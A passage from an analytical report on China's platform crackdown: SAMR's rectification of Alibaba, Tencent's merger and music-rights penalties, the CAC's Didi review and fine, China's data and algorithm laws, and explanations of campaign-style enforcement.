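Some points dealt with competition law, such as reporting mergers and training executives. Others concerned how the platform worked. SAMR wanted Alibaba to use "objective and neutral" search algorithms, promptly publish any punishment of a merchant, and charge fair fees. In point 14, SAMR asked Alibaba to open up its data and payment systems and make its services work with those of other platforms. In point 15, it asked the company to compete through technological innovation and better service, but did not name any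 technology.

Alibaba had until 30 April to submit a plan, and then to send SAMR a report on its own compliance by 31 December each year for three years. The guidance letter was in principle advice, but the penalty decision required Alibaba to carry out "comprehensive rectification" based on it, and Alibaba was unlikely to treat it as optional after just paying 18 billion yuan. Pekingnology predicted that the reporting would create a regular channel for "window guidance", Chinese regulators' informal instructions to companies.

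SAMR soon extended the method to the rest of the industry. In April 2021 it summoned 34 leading platforms, told them to correct their own conduct and gave each a separate list of demands. The National Anti-Monopoly Bureau reported that "choose one of two" had largely stopped across the platform economy by the end of the year. If the report is right, most of those companies changed their behaviour without being penalised for exclusivity.

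### Tencent's mergers and music rights

SAMR pursued Tencent through merger control. Companies must report mergers above a certain size before completing them, and the platforms had often failed to do so. In 2021 SAMR penalised 98 unreported deals in the internet sector, by Tencent, Alibaba, Didi, ByteDance and others. The maximum fine, according to South China Morning Post's *China antitrust*, was 500,000 yuan (about $77,000) per company for each deal, which is negligible for a company of Tencent's size.

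Many of the deals were for less than half of a company's shares. SAMR still treated them as mergers when they gave the investor a veto over major business decisions, because a veto can amount to control. SAMR could therefore review much of the platforms' investment in smaller companies.

On 10 July 2021 SAMR blocked the merger of Huya and Douyu, two video game streaming sites. Tencent already controlled Huya and was behind the plan. Tencent also ran many of the games people watched on the sites, so SAMR feared that it would stop rival sites from streaming its games and deny rival game companies a place to promote theirs. Tencent offered commitments, but SAMR judged them insufficient. SAMR had never before prohibited a merger of platform companies.

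Two weeks later SAMR penalised Tencent for buying 61.64% of China Music Corporation in 2016 without reporting the deal. According to Marketing-Interactive's *Tencent Music given 30 days to give up exclusive music licensing rights*, the two companies had held about 30% and 40% of exclusive music rights, and Tencent ended up with more than 80%. SAMR fined Tencent 500,000 yuan, but it also gave the company 30 days to end its exclusive contracts with record companies, with limited exceptions for independent musicians and new songs, and banned large advance payments that would raise competitors' costs.

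Shang's *SAMR imposes penalty and unprecedented conditions to restore competition* notes that the authority had never before imposed such conditions over an unreported merger, and that the conditions reached beyond the deal itself. Yicai Global's *Tencent gives up exclusive music rights on regulator orders, shares rise* reported that Tencent Music told the record companies before the deadline, and that most of the contracts had ended by the start of September. Where a contract was still running, the owners could license their songs to others.

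Alibaba's fine was about 36,000 times as large as Tencent's in the music case. Yet within weeks, the music order took away an asset that Tencent had spent years accumulating. The size of a fine is a poor measure of how much the state has changed a company's business.

### What the law left open

The ban on exclusive dealing by dominant companies had been in force since 2008, and the range of possible fines and the procedure were also public before SAMR opened the case. SAMR followed the required steps, notifying Alibaba on 6 April 2021 of the penalty it intended to impose and of the company's right to comment and request a hearing.

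The law didn't specify when SAMR should act, or against whom. JD.com, a rival retailer, had complained to regulators about the practice in 2015 and sued Alibaba in 2017, but no regulator took serious action. Part of the delay was because SAMR didn't exist until 2018 and began to study the internet sector only in 2019. But that doesn't explain why the case began seven weeks after Ant's listing was suspended. A Party economic conference had called for stronger anti-monopoly enforcement just days before the raid. The National Anti-Monopoly Bureau describes its work in 2021 as carrying out a decision of the Party leadership and the State Council to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital", a phrase that isn't a legal test. The most plausible explanation is that SAMR had a sound case and the political climate determined its timing.

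The speed was also partly a choice. SAMR took 17 months to decide a price-fixing case against a drug company, which it concluded in the same month as Alibaba's. A provincial authority took almost three years to decide a case against a gas supplier. But SAMR decided another abuse-of-dominance case, against the drug maker Simcere, in about four months, so Alibaba wasn't the only company to get a quick decision.

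Alibaba sped up the end of the process further by waiving its rights to comment and to a hearing, and SAMR issued the final decision four days after the notice, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. The company then had 60 days to ask for a review or sue, though neither would have suspended the penalty. Instead, it accepted the fine in a public letter, as JURIST's *China fines Alibaba $2.75 billion in nation's largest antitrust penalty* (2021) reports. In the letter, *A Letter to Our Customers and to the Community* (2021), Alibaba said it was "full of gratitude and respect" for the government's regulation and support.

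The internal chats would have made the case hard to win, and SAMR gave credit for cooperation. Alibaba also had other matters pending with the authorities, including its own unreported mergers and Ant's restructuring. Whatever the reason, no judge examined the market definition, the evidence or the 4% rate. Zhang warns that agencies can easily go too far when courts don't check them. The 4% rate suggests that SAMR used some restraint, though no court required it to.

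### The end of supervision

On 30 August 2024, eight months after the last compliance report was due, SAMR announced that Alibaba had completed its rectification. China Fund News' *The SAMR Announced Alibaba’s Three-Year Antitrust Review Comes to a Close* (2024) reported the regulator's statement that Alibaba had completely stopped the "choose one of two" practice. The Edge Malaysia (2024) reported that the regulator also credited Alibaba with better service for shoppers, and that the company's shares rose more than 4% in premarket trading in New York. Alibaba had called the day of the fine a new starting point. It also called the 2024 announcement a "new starting point for development", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *E-commerce Giant Alibaba Has Completed 3-year 'Rectification' Period* (2024).

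SAMR judged the success of its own intervention, partly from reports Alibaba wrote about itself. The claim that forced exclusivity ended is still fairly credible, because merchants and competitors would notice if it returned and would have good reason to complain.

Alibaba was much slower to open its sites to rivals' services. According to China Policy's *Alibaba completes three-year state rectification and integrates WeChat Pay*, it opened some less important platforms but kept blocking WeChat Pay, Tencent's payment service, on Taobao and Tmall. Progress was slow until late 2023, when a weak economy pushed the technology companies to cut side businesses that were doing badly. Alibaba accepted WeChat Pay more than three years after SAMR asked for more openness. Commercial pressure may have contributed as much to this as SAMR's guidance did.

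### Research and strategy

A competition fine gives the state very little say over what a company does next. Alibaba lost 18.2 billion yuan that it could have spent on research, but SAMR didn't tell it how to spend the rest of its money. The guidance went further, since rules on search rankings, fees and payment systems affect how a platform makes money. Merger control affects strategy even more directly. Tencent could not combine the two streaming sites, and after 2021 any platform buying competitors to grow had to expect SAMR to examine the purchase.

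SAMR's decision counted Alibaba's cloud computing business, the largest in China, and its advanced AI among the sources of its market power, but SAMR gave no orders about either. Alibaba could choose its own research projects, hire whoever it liked and train any model it wanted. Nothing in the 16 points required the heavy spending on AI that came later.

Zhang sees a less direct influence. She argues that the crackdown as a whole gave the government great leverage to nudge technology companies towards cutting-edge technology, because they protect themselves by following the leadership's priorities. This is plausible for a company in Alibaba's position in 2021, but hard to prove, because Alibaba had commercial reasons to invest in cloud computing and AI anyway. If such pressure worked, it did so through the company's fear of another investigation. SAMR had no means of checking the quality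 of the research.

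## Didi and the new powers over data

Ant needed a Chinese exchange's permission to sell its shares, but Didi arranged its sale so that it needed no Chinese permission. The seller was an offshore holding company that controlled the Chinese business through contracts. Caixin's *How Didi’s Rush to Raise Funds in U.S. Backfired* (2021) reports that foreign listings of this kind didn't require approval, though Didi warned investors in its prospectus that the securities regulator might interpret the rules differently. The CAC therefore had no formal procedure for stopping the sale when it became worried about Didi's data.

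### From the listing to the delisting

Didi applied to list in the United States in April 2021. It had 493 million users a year and accounted for 88% of ride-hailing trips in China. It also held detailed maps and a live record of who was travelling where. According to Bloomberg's *China asked Didi to delay IPO on data concern three months ago*, regulators including the CAC asked it that month to delay the listing because they feared that American disclosure requirements might put the data into foreign hands. Euronews (2021), citing the Wall Street Journal, says the advice came some weeks before the listing and adds that the CAC urged Didi to review its network security. Didi's investors were pressing for a payout, and the company went ahead.

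Didi's shares began trading in New York on 30 June. The company raised $4.4 billion, more than any Chinese company had raised in the United States since Alibaba in 2014. No one rang the exchange's bell to mark the listing, and employees heard the news hours later and were told not to discuss it on social media.

On 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of Didi and stopped it from registering new users. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app, and on 9 July it extended the order to 25 more of the company's apps. It also opened reviews of two other companies that had just listed in the United States, the truck-booking company Full Truck Alliance and the recruitment service Boss Zhipin. China Policy's *Didi provoked Beijing's fury* describes how officials from seven agencies, including the Ministry of State Security, arrived at Didi's offices on 16 July.

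The legal basis for the CAC's action against Didi was thin. The 2020 review rules covered operators of critical infrastructure that bought network equipment or services that might endanger national security. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) points out that selling shares in New York didn't appear to involve any such purchase, and questions whether the CAC had clear authority to halt registrations or take down the apps. On 10 July, eight days after it opened the case, the CAC published draft rules that would make foreign listings a ground for review.

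In May 2022 Didi announced that it would leave the New York exchange, and its shares stopped trading there in June. The company gave no reason. Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst who contributed to DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022), had little doubt that officials had pressed Didi to leave. By then the review had lasted almost a year, although the rules allowed about three and a half months even for contested cases.

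### The findings and the fine

The two executives whom the CAC fined along with Didi on 21 July 2022 were the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu. The CAC counted 16 violations, which it grouped under eight headings. DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022) translates the list:

| What Didi did, according to the CAC | Items of data |
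|---|---|
| Took screenshots from users' photo albums | 11.96 million |
| Collected too much clipboard content and too many lists of installed apps | 8.323 billion |
| Collected too much data about passengers: faces | 107 million |
| – age groups | 53.5 million |
| – occupations | 16.3 million |
| – family relationships | 1.38 million |
| – home and work addresses | 153 million |
| Collected too many precise locations, for example while the app ran in the background | 167 million |
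| Collected too much data on drivers' education | 142,900 |
| Stored drivers' identity numbers without encryption | 57.8 million |
| Analysed where passengers meant to travel, without clearly telling them | 53.976 billion |
| Analysed their city of residence in the same way | 1.538 billion |
| Analysed their business trips and holidays in the same way | 304 million |
| Kept asking car-pool passengers for irrelevant telephone permissions | No figure |
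| Explained 19 purposes for handling data inaccurately or unclearly | No figure |

The total came to 64.709 billion items. About 83% of them were Didi's analyses of where passengers meant to travel. Any ride-hailing company has to do some of this analysis, but the CAC objected that Didi hadn't clearly told passengers about it. The screenshots and unencrypted identity numbers are more alarming, but they make up about a thousandth of the total.

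The CAC didn't explain how it calculated Didi's fine of 8.026 billion yuan. Caixin's *Didi Fined $1.2 Billion for National Security and Data Violations* (2022) puts Didi's 2021 revenue at 178 billion yuan, so the fine was about 4.5% of revenue. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022) notes that this is close to the 5% maximum in the Personal Information Protection Law. The highest fine in the Data Security Law is 10 million yuan, so only the privacy law could support a fine this large, even though the case began with national security.

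Mingli Shi, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, objects that the CAC applied the privacy law retroactively. The CAC answered that the violations had begun in June 2015 and never stopped. But the law had been in force for less than nine of those 85 months, and the CAC didn't separate the data Didi handled after the law took effect from the rest.

The CAC also accused Didi of refusing to carry out regulators' clear requirements, "feigning compliance" and maliciously evading supervision. It said that Didi's data handling had seriously affected national security, and withheld the details on that ground. It never mentioned the New York listing, but some officials had privately used the same Chinese phrase for feigned compliance, *yang feng yin wei*, about the listing a year earlier, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s regulators suspect Didi’s US listing was ‘deliberate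 act of deceit’*. The charge may have referred to the listing, to Didi's conduct during the review, or to both. Other companies therefore had less guidance on what to avoid than they got from SAMR's long decision against Alibaba.

Just before the decision, IAPP (2022), an association of privacy professionals, relayed a report that paying the fine would bring Didi's apps back and allow the company to list in Hong Kong. The apps returned to the app stores in January 2023, a year and a half after the CAC removed them, and Didi could register new users again.

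### Defiance or misreading?

Didi denies ever receiving an explicit warning. *How Didi's data debacle doomed China's love affair with Wall Street* (Chandler, McGregor and Barrett, 2021) adds that the CAC had never before derailed a foreign listing and technically had no power to do so. Sources told the South China Morning Post, whose owner Alibaba was an investor in Didi, that Didi and the CAC had met in Beijing in the second quarter and left no written record. The CAC regarded such a meeting as a formal way to deliver an instruction, but Didi could take it as advice.

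Other agencies had sent different signals. A person close to the regulators told Caixin that the regulators had approved the listing "in principle" but wanted Didi to resolve the data question first, which might have taken long talks. A lawyer close to Didi said that no bank would have worked on the deal without some sign of approval from the securities regulator. In South China Morning Post's *Didi Chuxing ‘forced its way’ to a New York listing*, a source close to the company argued that regulators would have stopped the listing if there had been a real problem. But the regulators had no procedure for stopping it, and a regulatory source in the same article said that Didi had taken advantage of this.

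Mintz, an American law firm, quotes press reporting that officials in Beijing thought Didi would pause its listing, while Didi assured people in New York that it had approval to go ahead. Both impressions could have come from the same vague conversation. Didi also had strong reasons to interpret what it heard in its own favor. Its senior managers had received about $3 billion in stock options before the listing, and Thomas Gatley, an analyst quoted by Chandler and colleagues, thinks the company feared that a delayed share sale would never happen.

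*How Didi Misread China's Changing Regulatory Environment*, a Reuters report published by Asia Financial, says that Didi employed more than 200 people to deal with government, many of whom relied on personal contacts. When the CAC began to look into Didi's data during preparations for the company's listing, many insiders believed this team could "convince" the officials, which suggests that the officials had raised objections. Didi had good reason to think that official requirements were negotiable. Two sources said that only 20% to 30% of its Chinese business had all three required permits, and it had operated in Shanghai without a platform permit.

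Didi probably knew that the CAC wanted a delay and treated the request as negotiable. *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun, 2026) describes the listing as blatant defiance, which is how the CAC saw it too. That description fits what Didi knew, but it understates the authorities' part, because the CAC gave its instruction orally and without legal force, while other regulators appeared to consent. The South China Morning Post's sources said the listing had raised doubts about the CAC's competence, which gave its officials a reason to call the episode deceit.

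### The two data laws

China's legislature passed the Data Security Law in June 2021 and the Personal Information Protection Law that August. Neither was a response to Didi. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* shows that the privacy law had been in the legislature's annual plans since 2019. It also names the Party office that also operates as the CAC as one of the two principal drafters, so the agency that fined Didi had helped write the law that made the fine possible.

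The Data Security Law took effect in September 2021. It applies to anyone who collects, stores, uses or passes on data in mainland China, and it defines "data" as any record of information, electronic or not. More sensitive data carry heavier duties. Ministries and local authorities draw up catalogues of "important data", and companies that handle such data must appoint someone to be responsible for the data and send regulators periodic risk assessments. Data that bear on national security or the "lifelines" of the economy count as core data and are subject to even stricter rules.

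Several authorities share decisions about data. A central Party body for national security, in practice the National Security Commission, sets the strategy. Ministries supervise their own industries, and the CAC coordinates the regulation of online data. The police and the Ministry of State Security can demand data for national security or criminal investigations, and companies must cooperate. In DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), the maximum fine for a company that refuses is 500,000 yuan, though such a low fine would lead few companies to refuse the Ministry of State Security. Companies also need official approval before they give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency.

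Under Article 24, the state can review any data handling that may affect national security, and the result is final. A company can in principle challenge an ordinary fine through an administrative appeal or a lawsuit.

The Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021, as China Justice Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021) records. Under the law, a company that handles information about identifiable people needs their consent or another legal ground, such as a contract that can't be carried out without the information. Faces, precise movements and other sensitive details need separate consent. During an investigation, officials can question staff, copy records and inspect equipment. For serious violations, they can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue, and a responsible manager up to 1 million yuan, the amount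 Cheng and Liu each paid.

In principle, a fine under the privacy law can also be appealed, but it's less clear that anyone can take the CAC to court, because it is a Party office as well as a state one. The CAC's enforcement rules provide for appeals and lawsuits over its penalties, but DigiChina found no case against the central CAC and two conflicting ones against local offices. A court held in 2019 that the CAC's counterpart in Harbin wasn't an administrative body that could be sued, while the Shanghai office appeared as a defendant in 2020 without disputing that it could be one.

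### A company with two million users

The revised Cybersecurity Review Measures, in force since February 2022, closed the gap that Didi had used. A platform that holds the personal information of more than one million users must apply for a review before it lists abroad. The Cybersecurity Review Office, part of the CAC, runs the process with 12 other agencies. One of them, the securities regulator, was not included in the 2020 version.

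Suppose a company runs a language-learning app, holds the names and phone numbers of two million users, and wants to list in New York. It must apply for a cybersecurity review before submitting its listing documents to the exchange. The application includes a declaration, the company's own analysis of the national security risks, the draft listing documents and any "other materials" the review office requests. The measures don't require the company to hand over its user database, though "other materials" could include almost anything.

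DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised)* (2022) sets out the deadlines, from which the totals below follow:

| Step | Working days | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| The office decides whether a review is necessary | 10 | 10 |
| Preliminary review | 30, or 45 in a complex case | 40 to 55 |
| The other agencies reply | 15 | 55 to 70 |
| Special review, if the agencies disagree | 90 or more | 145 to 160 or more |

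If no one sees a problem, the company could be free to proceed after two weeks. An ordinary review takes 11 to 14 weeks, and a disputed one takes more than half a year. These periods don't include time spent waiting for any extra documents the office requests.

The reviewers would ask whether a foreign government could influence, control or misuse the data because of the listing. They would probably worry less about language students' names and phone numbers than they did about Didi's maps. If the agencies agree, the office issues the conclusion. If any agency disagrees, the case goes to special review, and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body above the CAC, must approve the outcome. A finding that the listing would harm national security ends the plan, and the measures provide no appeal. The company can complain only if it thinks the reviewers were biased or leaked its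 information.

With 900,000 users, the company wouldn't have to apply for a review, but it could still face one. Any of the 13 agencies can propose a review of data handling that may affect national security, and the office can start it once the Party commission approves. The 2020 rules had a similar approval step. If the CAC followed it in July 2021, the commission, which Xi then chaired, approved the Didi review.

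The company might list in Hong Kong instead. The measures use a Chinese word for "foreign" that normally excludes Hong Kong, and China Briefing's *A Close Reading of China’s New Cybersecurity Review Measures* reports that experts expected the rule not to apply there. Zhang argues that the extra reviews make China's own exchanges more attractive, which the authorities already wanted. Since March 2023, companies have also had to file their plans with the securities regulator for any listing outside the mainland, including in Hong Kong, even when they use an offshore holding company as Didi did.

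### Recommendation algorithms

In March 2022 the CAC and three other agencies brought in rules for algorithms that choose what users see. They apply to services in mainland China that rank search results, recommend videos, assign drivers to passengers or generate content. Users must be able to switch off personal recommendations. Companies may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and their front pages should favour "mainstream" values.

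A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register its algorithm within ten working days after launch. The company submits the type of algorithm, its area of use and a self-assessment, among other details, but does not have to submit the program's code or the data behind it. The CAC has 30 working days to check that the file is complete and then publishes a registration number. Regulators can see more during an inspection, because DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) requires companies to keep network records and give inspectors technical and data support.

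The rules themselves set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, a maximum of less than $16,000. The agencies can also suspend a service's updates, which would hurt a news or video app much more. The rules contain no appeal procedure, so a company would have to rely on the general law and face the same doubts about suing the CAC.

### Looser rules for sending data abroad

The CAC has since relaxed its rules on sending personal information abroad. Under measures it finalised in 2022, a company that held personal information on more than a million people needed a CAC security assessment before sending any of it abroad. The company could ask the CAC to reassess an unfavourable result, but the second result was final.

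In March 2024 the CAC raised the thresholds and began to count the people whose information a company sends abroad in a year, rather than everyone in its database. Most companies need no approval to send non-sensitive information about fewer than 100,000 people. Between 100,000 and a million they can use a standard contract or a certificate, and above a million they still need the assessment. For sensitive information, they need the assessment from 10,000 people. A company can also assume that its data aren't "important" unless the authorities have told it that they are or published a notice saying so. The language app could therefore send 50,000 customer records to a foreign supplier without approval, which it couldn't have done in 2022.

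The change made everyday business easier without reducing the CAC's power to open a security review. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, didn't reduce that power either. In CSET's translation, the law places cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership, and Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* notes a new passage on the healthy development of artificial intelligence. That passage promises state support for training data and computing infrastructure and closer monitoring of risks, but doesn't by itself give developers specific duties.

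### What reaches an AI developer's training data

An AI developer might train a model on its users' conversations, public web pages, licensed textbooks and mathematics problems written by another model. The Data Security Law covers all four because they are all records of information. The developer has only general duties, such as keeping the data secure and reporting leaks, unless some of the material counts as important or core data.

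The privacy law applies to the conversations and to web pages about identifiable people. A developer may use information that someone has already made public, within reasonable limits, unless that person objects. The law does not cover the machine-written problems, ordinary passages in the textbooks, or records that the developer has truly made anonymous. A developer can put most of its data outside the law by thoroughly removing personal details before training.

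Training a model doesn't by itself trigger a cybersecurity review. A chatbot company with more than a million users would face one if it wanted to list in New York, and the agencies could open one if they thought its data handling threatened national security. A laboratory that doesn't list abroad and raises no such concerns could train models for years without a review. The algorithm rules require providers to check their own models and data regularly, but only once they offer a service to users.

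None of these four sets of rules requires a developer to announce a training run or routinely show a regulator what went into it. The police and the Ministry of State Security can demand the data in a security or criminal case, but they have to know what to ask for. Separate rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, set standards for training data, but they too apply only to services offered to the public.

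## Who drove the campaign: the leader, the agencies or both

The authorities moved against Ant, Alibaba and Didi under different laws and for different stated reasons, but their actions look like one campaign because they began within eight months of one another and followed years of leniency. Scholars call this campaign-style enforcement, in which many agencies enforce the rules strictly for a time after a signal from the top, usually following a lax period. Zhang traces the method to the Party's revolutionary years, when it relied on mass movements because it had no state institutions. The Party later used similar methods against crime, corruption and pollution.

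If Xi or his colleagues ordered each case, the agencies only carried out orders. But if the leaders gave a general signal and the agencies picked the targets, the agencies had some power of their own, even though the leaders could have stopped them.

### From leniency to alarm

Zhang's model starts from leaders who have great power but little information, and from regulators whose careers depend on pleasing them.

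For years, officials could please China's leaders by leaving the platforms alone. After growth slowed in 2008, the leaders saw internet companies as a new source of it. In 2015 the State Council published "Internet Plus", a plan to bring digital technology into older industries, and ministries and provinces hurried to issue their own versions. The government called for a "tolerant and cautious" approach to platforms in its annual work reports from 2018 to 2020. The 2020 report came out in May, five months before Ma's speech.

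Regulators in those years took a much smaller risk by waiting than by restraining a successful company, because they could be blamed if growth slowed. Xi's anti-corruption drive also made officials afraid of taking any initiative. Every agency avoided some especially awkward questions. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, used offshore holding companies whose legal status was unclear, and officials feared that reviewing such companies' mergers would seem to legalise the structure. The two companies therefore made hundreds of acquisitions without notifying the competition authorities.

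Online finance had already gone through the same swing from neglect to severe regulation. Peer-to-peer lending sites, which matched small savers with borrowers, had no clear regulator, and their number rose from 50 in 2011 to 2,595 in 2015. One of the largest, Ezubao, turned out to be a fraud that paid old investors with new investors' money. More than 900,000 people lost almost 50 billion yuan, and there were protests in 34 cities. Regulators then tightened the rules so much that hardly any of these sites were left by late 2020.

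Ma's speech alarmed officials about the larger companies. A week later, on 31 October 2020, a financial coordinating committee chaired by Liu He decided that similar financial activities should follow similar rules, so Ant gained less by calling itself a technology company. A newspaper affiliated with the PBOC also rebutted the speech argument by argument over three days. Zhang takes these commentaries as strong evidence that the campaign began in the financial regulators' own conflict with Ant.

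It is harder to say how ignorant the leaders had been. In a speech of December 2021, Xi (2022), in *The Correct Understanding of Major Theoretical and Practical Problems of China's Development*, blamed the disorderly growth of private capital on "lack of awareness and lack of supervision". This is close to Zhang's explanation, but it also let Xi avoid saying that leniency had been official policy. The China Story's *The Dreary and the Dramatic* points out that in 2019 the State Council had published a list of abuses in the platform economy and assigned ministries to deal with them.

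Alibaba and Tencent also got reports to Xi and Premier Li Keqiang while officials were drafting the E-Commerce Law, which passed in 2018. Both leaders endorsed the view that the rules should help the industry develop, and the final law dropped or weakened many of the platforms' duties. So the leaders probably knew the outline of the problems but got too much of their information from the companies responsible.

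### Why the agencies became strict

Once the leaders had shown alarm, a regulator who did too little looked disloyal. Regulators also gained from being strict, because an agency with a prominent role could ask for more staff, money and legal powers.

SAMR benefited in all these ways. The 16 points it gave Alibaba went beyond competition law to cover consumer protection and other SAMR duties. Its competition bureau rose to vice-ministerial rank in November 2021 and reportedly planned to grow from about 40 officials to 100 and later 150. The CAC's review office, an obscure body set up in 2020, gained a say over foreign listings.

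These gains don't prove that the agencies acted to obtain them, because leaders can also reward an agency for obeying. The PBOC's behaviour is better evidence that agencies competed for authority. In January 2021 it published draft rules on online payments that defined the payments market for antitrust purposes and proposed breaking up dominant companies. But only SAMR could enforce the Anti-Monopoly Law, and that law didn't allow anyone to break up a company for abusing its dominance. Xi may have wanted Ant restrained, but he had no obvious reason to care which agency defined the payments market.

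The companies also kept some influence. SAMR's draft competition guidelines of November 2020 would have let it skip defining the market in difficult cases. Under the draft, a platform's data might also have counted as an essential facility, which a dominant company may have to share with competitors. The final version of February 2021 contained neither provision and gave companies more room to defend themselves. Zhang attributes this to lobbying. If that is right, lobbying still worked three months after Ant's listing collapsed, at least on technical points that the leaders were unlikely to track.

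### Five elements, then three features

Zhang has published the model in two versions. The 2022 article has five elements, whose initials spell "HAPPY":

| Element | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Leaders stand above regulators, regulators above companies, and companies above the public |
| Adaptability | Leaders shift their priorities between growth, stability and nationalism |
| Parochialism | Each regulator pursues its own agency's narrow interests |
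| Pliancy | Companies obey orders while trying to shape the rules in their favour |
| Yelp | Members of the public must complain loudly to be heard |

Hierarchy matters most, and the other four partly follow from it. Censorship, for example, keeps ordinary complaints from reaching top leaders, so they may not notice a grievance until it leads to protests or, in one case, a delivery driver setting himself on fire.

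In the model in Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024), hierarchy describes the structure of regulation, volatility its swings between too little and too much, and fragility its results. In an interview with Hendrix (*How China Regulates Tech*, 2024), Zhang explained fragility as the harm done by well-meant but heavy-handed rules. Officials notice the harm late and then reverse course. The earlier version of the model mainly explains why a crackdown comes suddenly, while the later one also explains why it ends and why the next one may begin. Yukyung Yeo's review of *High Wire* describes a feedback loop in which erratic enforcement destroys market confidence, and the state then uses that loss of confidence to justify further intervention.

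The model fits the sequence of events well, but it has no threshold for how serious a problem must become before leaders react, so it could hardly have predicted the date of the crackdown. Zhang also applies it to Covid policy, private tutoring and the property market. This suggests that the government does tend to act this way, though a model that fits so many reversals may be too flexible for evidence to disprove.

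The model also treats the top leadership as a single player, so it can help separate the leaders' part from the agencies' part, but it can't show whether Xi led his colleagues or acted with them. In a review of *High Wire* (2025), Yan calls Zhang "quite diplomatic" about Xi, whom Yan regards as the mastermind of the crackdown.

### Centralised agencies as an explanation

Other scholars focus on the 2018 reorganisation, which Zhang's model treats as background. They argue that the leaders' wishes alone can't explain why the three main cases went so differently. In their view, the reorganisation made enforcement faster and less fragmented but didn't cause the campaign.

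They rate each field of regulation by how many agencies can block a decision, how freely the main agency decides, and how closely it is tied to the Party.

| | Finance | Competition | Data security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies able to block a decision after 2018 | 3 (previously 4) | 1 (previously 3) | 1 |
| Freedom to decide | Greater for the PBOC, but other agencies still influence it | Medium (previously low) | High |
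| Ties to the Party | Separate from it | Looser than the CAC's | Merged with it |
| Centralisation overall | Low | Medium | High |
| Main case | Ant | Alibaba | Didi |
| Outcome | Abrupt | Rule-based | Swift but arbitrary |

In finance, no one settled the disagreement between the securities regulator and the PBOC over Ant until the last moment. SAMR alone enforced competition law but, as an ordinary government body, had to follow procedures. The CAC had few rivals and little outside supervision, so it could act quickly without explaining itself.

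The reasoning is plausible in each case, but three fields with one main case each are a small basis for a general pattern. Enforcement also did not become steadily more or less orderly as centralisation increased. The least and most centralised fields both produced sudden, poorly explained interventions, while the field in between produced the most careful decision. If the Alibaba and Didi outcomes had been reversed, one could have argued just as easily that more centralisation makes enforcement more orderly.

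Platform labour, a fourth field, makes the pattern less clear. Responsibility for platform workers remained divided among several agencies, and the leaders' signals led to little real enforcement. This supports the claim that agency structure affects enforcement. But if divided authority produces a last-minute intervention in finance and almost none in labour, low centralisation doesn't always lead to the same outcome.

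The ratings are also open to question. Yeo notes that rivalries inside SAMR continued after 2018, and wonders how the CAC can be both a "supra-regulator" and short of resources. The CAC shares its cybersecurity reviews with 12 other agencies. It opened the Didi case quickly but took 384 days to reach a penalty, while SAMR took 107 days to penalize Alibaba.

SAMR's case wasn't entirely orderly either. It opened with a one-sentence notice on SAMR's website. In Hendrix's interview, Zhang argues that SAMR meant to damage Alibaba's reputation, because it had never announced an investigation that way before. Alibaba's shares fell more than 13% the trading day after the notice, but rose about 7% when the fine came.

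The differences between the cases have simpler explanations. Ant and Didi were selling shares on fixed dates, so a late intervention was bound to look abrupt, while Alibaba faced no deadline. SAMR also had a competition law from 2008 with a settled procedure, whereas the main data laws took effect only after the Didi review had begun. The reorganisation probably made enforcement easier, but it can't explain the timing, because SAMR had held its powers since 2018 and opened no case against Alibaba until December 2020.

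### What the Politburo endorsed

On 11 December 2020, more than five weeks after the suspension of Ant's listing, Xi chaired a Politburo meeting to plan the next year's economic work. The main phrase in the official summary was a demand to stop capital, meaning large private companies and their investors, from expanding "in a disorderly fashion". Pekingnology's *Politburo meeting calls for "reinforcing anti-monopoly"*, the source of this translation, describes the phrase as unprecedented at that level. A few days earlier, the head of the State Council's information office had promised to prevent capital from manipulating public opinion.

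The agencies were already at work before the Politburo meeting. CGTN's *China vows to strengthen anti-monopoly efforts in 2021* (2020) reports that SAMR published its draft guidelines in November and the State Council then approved a joint committee of ministries. But the penalties came after the meeting. According to CGTN's *Review of 2020* (2020), SAMR announced within days that it would fine Alibaba and a Tencent subsidiary 500,000 yuan each for unreported mergers. The annual economic conference repeated the phrase the same week, and China Daily (2020) added that the policy wasn't aimed at the "normal development of capital". On 24 December SAMR opened the main Alibaba case.

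The Politburo didn't start the campaign, but its statement probably helped spread it beyond finance. The statement publicly committed all 25 members. After that, an official who protected a platform company would have been resisting a collective decision, not just the PBOC or a rumoured order from Xi.

The statement doesn't show that the decision was more than formally collective. The general secretary sets the agenda, and the published summary doesn't record who proposed the phrase or whether anyone objected. The statement also named no company, agency or penalty, so the regulators had to decide for themselves what counted as "disorderly".

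Later statements came from Xi himself. In the December 2021 speech he called for "traffic lights" to control capital, but opposed forcing companies to donate to charity. He also criticised officials for cutting carbon emissions in campaign style, which had led to power cuts, and said the Party leadership had not asked for this. Zhang's model predicts this kind of excess. But Xi made no such criticism of the platform regulators in his passage on capital.

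On 29 April 2022 Xi told the Politburo that regulating capital was a "major political issue" as well as an economic one. CGTN's *Xi stresses further regulations on capital expansions* (2022) reports that he connected it with common prosperity, national security and social stability. Supporters of almost any theory about the leaders' motives can quote this list because it is so broad.

### Testing the motives

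There are at least six such theories. Nearly all of them predict that the authorities would eventually restrain Alibaba, so the Alibaba fine is weak evidence for any one of them. Evidence that only one theory predicts would be more useful.

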